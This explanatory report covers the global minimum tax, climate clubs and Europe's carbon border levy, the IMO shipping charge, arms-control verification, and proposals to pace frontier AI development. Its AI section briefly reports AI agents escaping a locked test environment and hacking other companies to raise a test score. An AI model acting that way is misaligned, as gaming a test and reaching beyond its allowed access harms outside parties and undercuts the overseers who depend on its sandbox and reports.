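Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, points out that the OECD's 2023 projection was roughly three times as high, at about 9% of corporate tax revenue. Michel directs tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The OECD study found that effective rates rose by 1.7 percentage points, and he calculates from other research that this will eventually reduce investment by about 8%. One year of data can't rule that out, because companies plan factories years ahead.

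He also argues that countries could have taxed their own multinationals without a global system, as the United States did. But a smaller country that does this alone gives its companies a reason to move their headquarters, and it can't tax foreign rivals that still pay 5%. The shared rules were meant to solve that problem.

The OECD (2026) now expects the tax to raise global corporate tax revenue by 3.2% to 5.4% a year, even with the American exemption. It also expects profit shifting to fall by 22.6% to 44.6%. These figures come from a model, and the effects may take time.

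Much of the early money is going to the low-tax countries, as the order of the rules would suggest. Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax, as quoted in Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026). This is good news for low-tax countries that feared a mass departure. The small country in the earlier example would collect $10.5 billion at 15% if all the mobile profit stayed, but only $1.5 billion if it all left.

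High-tax countries gain less directly. They benefit if companies stop shifting profits, but the 15% minimum is still well below most of their own rates. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland is unlikely to reach its government's revenue forecast of 1.5 to 3.5 billion francs in the next few years, partly because of the American exemption.

Indonesia's tax office identified 22,662 taxpayers that appeared to fall under the global minimum tax rules, but only 25% of them had complied by October 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026). Some of the others may be struggling with unfamiliar and complicated paperwork rather than evading the tax.

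Governments have promised to review the American arrangement by 2029. They will check whether companies are moving their headquarters to escape the rules or shifting profits to low-tax countries without a domestic top-up tax. They have committed to act on any substantial risk, but the OECD text doesn't specify how. If they tried to apply the backstop to American companies again, they would probably face the same threat of retaliation as in 2025.

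## Can penalties on outsiders hold a climate agreement together?

The minimum tax lets its members collect what an outsider chooses not to charge. If a country stays out of a climate treaty and keeps burning coal, the members have no similar way to make up for the emissions cuts it didn't make, and it still benefits from theirs. Some economists therefore want the members to penalise outsiders through trade.

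### Why treaties end up small or shallow

Suppose each of ten identical countries gains $1 billion a year from every unit of emissions that any of them cuts. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2 billion dollars, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting only in its own interest stops at one unit, because a second would cost it $1.5 billion and bring it only $1 billion. If all ten acted for the common good, each would cut ten units, since every unit is worth $10 billion to the group.

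Suppose some countries sign a treaty and choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group. With *m* members, each member cuts *m* units, while each outsider still cuts one.

| Members | Total cut (units) | Yearly gain per member | Yearly gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | $9.5bn |
| 2 | 12 | $10bn | $11.5bn |
| 3 | 16 | $11.5bn | $15.5bn |
| 4 | 22 | $14bn | $21.5bn |
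| 9 | 82 | $41.5bn | $81.5bn |
| 10 | 100 | $50bn | – |

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties can survive without an outside authority to enforce them. In his model, a treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Here, a treaty of three countries is barely stable. A member that left would get $11.5 billion, the same as it gets by staying, and a fourth country would get $14 billion by joining but $15.5 billion by staying out. A treaty of all ten is worth $50 billion to each country, but it is far from stable because a country that left would get $81.5 billion. The stable treaty achieves 16 of a possible 100 units of cuts.

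William Nordhaus notes in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that when countries are identical and face costs of this kind, only two or three stay in the agreement, regardless of how many countries there are or how much damage emissions do. Barrett also modelled countries that meet repeatedly and can retaliate, and again found that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

A large treaty can last if it requires very little. If all ten countries agreed to cut 1.1 units each, a country would gain only $5 million a year by leaving. But together they would cut only 11 units, compared with 10 without a treaty, so the agreement would hardly be worth negotiating.

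Nordhaus estimates that governments acting alone would charge an average carbon price (a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide) of about 12% of the efficient level. He assumes that countries differ only in size. His estimate is higher than the 10% that ten countries of equal size would charge because large economies bear a larger share of the damage they cause.

### A club with a tariff

Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can impose through a tax or a market in emission permits. To make staying out expensive, members also put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, whether or not its production caused much pollution.

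A tariff on outsiders can sustain a modest carbon price much more easily than a high one. In the ten-country example, suppose the club sets a carbon price at which each member cuts four units. If nine countries comply, the tenth gains $4.5 billion a year by leaving, so a tariff that costs it $5 billion is enough to keep it in, and the ten together cut 40 units. If the carbon price is high enough that each member cuts ten units, a country gains $40.5 billion by leaving, and the same tariff is far too weak. When each member cuts *q* units, the gain from leaving is (*q* − 1)²/2 billion dollars, so it rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff costs an outsider about the same whatever the carbon price is.

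Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries, and covers carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne with tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brings in nearly every region. At $50, fairly low tariffs still produce high participation. At $100, participation falls well short of full even with a 10% tariff.

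The penalties in these calculations are roughly comparable in size to the harm. With a carbon price of $25 and a 2% tariff, the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside the agreement. It would also emit about 800 million tonnes more a year than if it joined, which would do $16 billion of damage to other countries.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, built a more detailed model with 18 industries and let outsiders retaliate with their own tariffs. The penalties are also harsher, since club members choose the trade taxes that take the most from outsiders. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join, so that nobody would have to pay the penalties. If the EU and the United States found the club, that price is $53 a tonne, and global emissions fall by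 18.6%. With China as a third founder, it is $89, and emissions fall by 28%, which is 68% of the reduction an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. A club founded by the EU alone would achieve about 33% of that ideal reduction.

The two studies roughly agree on the carbon price that a club without China among its founders could sustain, but they disagree about whether that price is high enough. Nordhaus's central estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was about $24, so a club that could sustain a price of $50 looked more than adequate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour put the damage at $156, about three times the price that the EU and the United States could sustain.

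Iverson (2024) suggests easier terms for reluctant countries. A small first tier of countries would set its own carbon price, and everyone else would avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of that price. The first tier would have a reason to raise its price, because the others would have to raise theirs too. In his model, the EU and the United States form a stable first tier, and the world makes about a third of the efficient emissions cuts. Both designs rely heavily on the United States, whose government now opposes mandatory carbon pricing for ships.

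### Who would impose the tariff?

Nordhaus argues that tariffs, unlike most punishments, can benefit the countries that impose them if those countries have a large market. Suppose the club imports $100 billion of goods a year from an outsider and imposes a 2% tariff. If the outsider's exporters lower their prices by 1% to keep their customers, the club's buyers pay about $1 billion more, but its governments collect about $2 billion. The club gains about $1 billion, minus the value of any trade it loses.

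If the exporters don't lower their prices, the buyers pay the whole $2 billion and the club gains nothing. Economists who studied the 2018 US tariffs found that American buyers paid nearly all of the cost, so Nordhaus may be too optimistic here. Even if a country gains overall, the firms that buy the imports lose and can lobby for exemptions.

Trade law is another obstacle. Garg (2026) explains in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to treat all their trading partners equally and to keep tariffs below agreed ceilings. A tariff on every non-member of the club would break the first promise and often the second. Nordhaus accepts this and proposes amending trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. But every WTO member must accept a change to the equal-treatment rule, so the countries facing the penalty could block it.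 *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) instead proposes a club that its designers argue could start at once under existing law.

The club could also be unfair to poor countries, which have done little to cause climate change and may have more urgent uses for the money. Bourany (2025) points out in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* that free-riding gets worse when countries differ in how much climate change hurts them and how much a carbon tax costs them. Nordhaus would exempt countries below a certain income. He is wary of letting members pay one another to take part, because they might never agree on how to divide the gains. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and another pair can then overturn that deal. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments* argues instead that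 payments to poorer members are necessary to keep them in.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both trade penalties and payments. Its members banned imports of the chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to non-members starting in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing refrigerators and other products that contained the chemicals. China and India stayed out until richer members set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

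It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the trade bans. The bans were credible because members were giving up these chemicals anyway and lost little by refusing to trade in them, and a country that stayed out risked losing its supply. But countries also had unusually little reason to stay out. American officials estimated that the cuts would benefit the United States even if no other country made them, mainly by preventing skin cancer. This resembles a treaty in the ten-country example that requires cuts only slightly above what each country would make alone. Coal and oil are much harder to replace, so the protocol is weaker evidence that a trade penalty could hold together a treaty with a high carbon price.

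The protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned chemical than it would have if countries were obeying the ban, and others traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

In 2016 the members extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. More than 160 countries have accepted this amendment, but its ban on trade with non-members doesn't start until 2033.

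### Europe's levy on imported carbon

Since January 2026 the EU has charged for the emissions from producing imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The levy, called the carbon border adjustment mechanism, is meant to give foreign producers the same carbon costs as European ones when they sell in the EU, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Without the levy, production might move to countries that have no carbon price.

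Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €80. When the levy takes full effect in 2034, the importer will owe €160 for each tonne of steel. If the steelmaker halves its emissions, the importer will owe €80. If the steelmaker's government charges €80 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer will owe nothing, because the EU deducts carbon prices paid abroad.

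That deduction gives foreign governments some reason to tax carbon themselves, much as the minimum tax gives low-tax countries a reason to collect their own top-up. But the incentive is weak. A country that sells the EU one of every 100 tonnes of steel it makes could collect the €160 on that tonne itself by introducing the same carbon price at home. Its steelmakers would then also pay €160 on each of the other 99 tonnes.

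China is close to this example. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) estimates that the levy covers only 0.8% of China's flat steel output. By 2034, it could cost Chinese exporters €935 million a year across all covered goods, after allowing for higher prices in Europe. But if China sent the EU its cleanest products, its exporters would gain €147 million overall, and the rest of its industry could carry on as before.

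The main difference between a border adjustment and a club penalty is that a border adjustment prices only the carbon in imported goods, while a club penalty presses a government to price the country's other emissions too. The EU imports more than €500 billion of goods from China each year, so a 2% tariff on all of them would come to over €10 billion. Making cleaner steel wouldn't reduce that amount, because China could avoid the tariff only by adopting the club's carbon price across its economy.

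Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found that adding even the best-designed border taxes to each country's own carbon tax would cut global emissions by only another 1.3%, or 3.4% of the further cut that ideal carbon pricing could achieve. One reason is that border taxes don't apply to goods that countries don't trade. They also lower the world price of fossil fuels, which encourages countries without a carbon price to burn more. A third reason is that the modeled taxes are based on each industry's national average emissions, so a single firm gains nothing by becoming cleaner. This applies less to the EU's levy, because firms selling to the EU can report their own emissions.

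### How other countries have responded

So far the levy has mostly drawn together countries that already price carbon. Norway and Iceland will apply it to their own imports from January 2027 (Silva, 2026, *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027*). Britain will start its own levy at the same time, and a draft law would exempt European goods from it (Silva, 2026, *UK proposes CBAM exemption for EU, EEA, Swiss steel*). In November, Britain and the EU finished negotiating a link between their carbon markets, which they hope to start in January 2028. The link could spare about £6.5 billion of British exports from the EU's charge (Business Quarter, 2026, *UK–EU carbon agreement targets industrial export costs*). The three countries are behaving rather like members of a small club, but none of them needed to be pushed to price carbon.

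Countries further away have mostly objected or bargained. The WTO set up a panel in September 2026 to hear Russia's complaint against the levy. In October, the United States began examining the levy as a possible trade barrier, according to Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026). India has sought relief through its trade deal with the EU, and an Indian official said the deal would address exporters' difficulties with the levy (PTI's *India-EU Trade Deal Set to Address CBAM Hurdles, Says Official* (2026)). Many developing countries strongly oppose the levy at the WTO, according to the advocacy group Third World Network.

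The EU is nevertheless expanding it. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed that from 2028 it would also cover 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium. This would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. Both institutions still have to formally adopt the deal.

The same deal shows that members may not tolerate much economic harm. *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the deal allows temporary exemptions when "serious and unforeseen circumstances" would harm the EU's own market. *Member countries back EU Commission's carbon border tax kill switch* (Makuch, 2026) notes that governments had set a higher financial threshold for using this power than the European Commission wanted. The higher threshold should make exemptions rarer, but importers facing a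 sudden rise in costs now have a specific exemption to lobby for.

### A carbon price for ships

Shipping, which produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, ought to be easier to regulate than steel. Under the conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, countries that accept a rule can enforce it on any ship that enters their ports, even if the ship is registered in a country that rejected the rule. A shipowner therefore gains little by registering in such a country.

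In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It set two limits on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses, and both would tighten over time. Ships that exceeded either limit would have to buy "remedial units", at a higher price if they exceeded both. The money would go into a fund whose uses would include helping developing countries switch to cleaner shipping.

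The framework still needed formal adoption in October 2025. Before that meeting, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge. The members then voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision by a year.

Here the outsider threatened the penalties. In the ten-country example, a $5 billion tariff is enough to hold a country that would gain $4.5 billion by leaving. If a powerful outsider threatens each member with a $1 billion loss for staying, leaving becomes worth $5.5 billion and the club falls apart. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model doesn't capture this, because it lets outsiders retaliate only through trade taxes and assumes the club's founders never give way.

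The framework survived another American attempt to weaken it in September 2026, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026). But the members didn't vote on it when they met again in London in December. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) notes that most members still supported its basic design, including the two limits and the fund. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision would make later cooperation harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

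Instead, the members agreed on the outline of a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the text would set a single limit at first and split it into two at an unspecified date. Shipowners who missed the limit could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and could earn a return. A company might then profit from breaking the limit, and the money would probably go to the most profitable projects rather than the poorest islands.

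Dominguez expects the next talks, in April 2027, to focus on the new text. If the members adopt it, the rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from January 2030. Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, may take the matter to the International Court of Justice. Large ships last about 25 years, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), so many ordered during the delay will still be sailing in 2050.

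## Have rival powers kept limits on arms, and could they keep limits on AI?

A country that secretly breaks an arms agreement may become strong enough to defeat the countries that kept it, whereas one that stays out of a climate agreement mostly saves money. Rival powers have still managed to limit some of their most important weapons, mainly ones that are large, slow to build and easy to count, such as battleships. In 2026 the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies asked for limits on their own race, but AI is much harder to count than those weapons.

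### Fewer battleships, more cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large new battleships that they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
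|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries agreed not to start new ones for ten years. Of the 16 capital ships that Congress had authorised in 1916, the United States finished three as planned, turned two into aircraft carriers and scrapped the other 11. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, although it would have fallen somewhat anyway as the country demobilised.

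Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' telegrams, so the American negotiators knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. To match the Japanese fleet, the United States would have had to send three-fifths of its own across the ocean to fight far from a well-equipped base. The promise therefore gave Japan a defensive advantage, which made a smaller navy easier to accept.

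The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a navy could have. Most earlier cruisers had been smaller, but navies now built right up to the limit, since a smaller ship might meet a stronger one. Talks on capping cruisers failed in 1927 because Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, limited the United States to 18 heavy cruisers, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12. Designers then put more effort into cruisers with 6-inch guns. Japan's *Mogami* carried fifteen of these, which the navy later replaced with 8-inch guns. Still, a cruiser cost far less than a battleship, so the rivalry in cruisers was cheaper than the earlier one in battleships.

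Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits ended in 1936. Japan's leaders increasingly wanted an empire in Asia, and the treaty hindered them by keeping their navy smaller than its rivals'. That conflict ended the treaty, not secret cheating. The limits had lasted almost 15 years, about three times as long as the average cartel.

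### What inspectors might also see

The naval treaties had no inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that none were needed. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report a secret one long before it could fight. Small violations were harder to spot. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British workers found that it was about 10% over the weight limit. But an excess that small hardly changed the balance between navies.

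The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but reached no agreement. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men quickly, so only close inspection could have shown whether anyone was complying. Britain opposed such inspections partly because its stocks of some war materials had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it if it found out. American officials worried that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

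Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

The earlier repeated game can illustrate the problem, with the same payoffs of 3 for holding back together, 5 for cheating and 1 once the agreement collapses. If a cheat has a probability *p* of being caught in each round, keeping the agreement pays when

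δ(1 + *p*) ≥ 1.

With a discount factor δ of 0.8, *p* must be at least 25%. Now suppose the inspectors' findings would give their government a probability *q* of disabling the other state for good. As before, the government will refrain from attacking only if δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5, so with the same δ, *q* can't exceed 37.5%.

Suppose neither state can detect anything without inspections. If each percentage point of detection also adds one point to the inspecting state's chance of a successful attack, any inspection system with a detection rate between 25% and 37.5% will work. But if it adds two points, inspections just good enough to deter cheating give that state a 50% chance of a successful attack, and no agreement is possible.

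Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a rival would notice a violation at once and respond as it would have without an agreement, so the violator would be no better off than if there had never been one. Both sides would have saved the cost of arming until the violation.

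Iraq is their clearest example of failure. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The most disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

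As evidence of how rare arms control is, Coe and Vaynman point to military spending, which took about 2.2% of the world's output, or $2.7 trillion, in 2016. The three rivalries they study, over Iraq, between the world wars and in the Cold War, account for almost 40% of global arming in the past two centuries. That figure includes all the arming in rivalries where the trade-off arose at least some of the time, so it doesn't show how much an agreement could have prevented without the trade-off. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the Cold War superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. That would make their treaties somewhat like a cartel, and a rival outside the cartel might not find them worth joining.

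### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it included no inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. From the early 1970s much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned that story in 1980 but couldn't prove what had happened. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin,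 admitted that the programme existed.

The cheating therefore went on for more than 15 years before other governments had strong proof. In the simple model, an agreement survives a 15-year delay in detection only if the parties discount the future at less than about 5% a year. Retaliation in kind was also unlikely. The United States had given up germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it could rely on nuclear weapons, and it had little wish to restart.

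Governments later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its defence laboratories and drug companies. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a dangerous quantity of bacteria can fit in a small room. To catch cheats, inspectors would have had to go almost everywhere, which would have put more secrets at risk.

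### Counting warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union had more success limiting nuclear missiles. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the spy satellites that had arrived in between, which let each side count the other's missile silos from space.

Satellites were less useful for tracking medium-range missiles on trucks, which could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any missile site at any time. The Soviet government refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors visit secret American factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 gave inspectors much less access. Each side could keep inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, and a sensor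 would check whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken its forces.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host country could cover the warheads to hide their design.

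The treaty worked for about a decade. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, during its war in Ukraine. In 2023 it suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. The two countries had extended the treaty for five years in 2021, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA. It allowed no further extension, so the limits would lapse in February 2026 unless the two governments agreed on something else.

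In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep observing them. President Trump said experts should work on a new and better treaty instead, and Russia's foreign minister said a few days later that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. For the first time in more than half a century, no treaty capped the two largest nuclear arsenals. Mutual restraint may continue without a treaty, but it is more fragile, because both countries can add warheads to missiles they already have and neither has the right to inspect the other's missiles to count them.

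American officials also want any new agreement to include China, which was never part of New START. China had about 600 warheads in 2025. As its arsenal grows, the old terms become less attractive to the United States and Russia, which is also how outsiders broke up cartels.

Some critics think that verification matters less than what governments do with the results. NIPP (2026), a paper from a hawkish American institute, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The history of the treaty on medium-range missiles partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 but didn't leave the treaty until 2019. That was a long delay, though the violation never threatened to disarm the United States. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) examines an earlier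 step, whether adversaries want to negotiate at all. Relations between the two governments got worse between 2011 and 2022, even though the inspection rules of New START remained at least as good.

### The race between AI companies

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company paused its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to adjust. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors.

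A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for an "international effort".

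Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors already have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common limits, and finally their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and he notes that some coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

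The White House chose a lighter approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead and letting the companies police themselves.

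*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. The most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day version. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

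Amodei thinks good practices can spread without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says rivals then take more interest in those practices. Competition would then reward a costly value, as it does when firms win by pleasing their customers. This works only for practices that recruits care about and that don't reduce a company's lead too much.

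### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, has estimated the effects of these delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
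| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research continues in the meantime.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. They explain that the delay is so short because researchers can keep using the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and the model's forecasts are very uncertain.

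Other limits could shift the race to whatever they don't cover. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same score on this kind of measure, but o3 was much more capable. Much of its advantage came from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and rewards a model for good results. A cap on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, just as the naval treaty's cap on battleships encouraged navies to build cruisers.

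Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. For example, they could train a very capable model that never used the letter "Z" and so predicted ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is closer to limiting a navy's total tonnage than to limiting the design of one type of ship.

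### Who gains from a slowdown?

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that when the leaders of several AI companies called for limits at the start of December, the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. He was accusing the companies of wanting rules that suit them and keep out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

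The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A large company can easily afford audits and evaluators that might strain a smaller one trying to catch up. But a waiting period probably hurts the leader most, because it has to leave the best model unused. The companies' motives are a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but they don't settle whether the rules would work. Existing boat owners supported fishing quotas they received for free, and those quotas still ended the race to catch fish.

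The most common argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. Anthropic has argued, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies must stay ahead. It says they have a large lead in computing power, but that Chinese companies aren't far behind in model quality. Delay could also do harm even without a rival. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so if he is right, a year's delay would mean the deaths of people who could have been saved. He calls a full pause both infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to the argument about China. He says the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls on advanced chips.

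Lifland doubts that this is enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead would last. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China raced ahead anyway, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This resembles the strategy of holding back until the other side defects, except that pausing first is riskier if the other side can overtake you before you respond.

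### An agreement with China

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario showing what such an agreement might achieve, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has a stricter proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the two countries restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research until work could proceed safely. Verification is central to the design because the parties don't trust each other.

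As with battleships, a rival has some chance of finding the data centres that train the largest AI models, even without inspections, because they are big and need a great deal of electricity and many specialised chips. But an AI data centre looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions. Aircraft factories posed a similar problem in the 1920s. If better methods allow companies to train powerful models with less hardware, training will become harder to detect, as germ weapons programmes are. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, concludes that traditional arms control is a poor fit for advanced AI.

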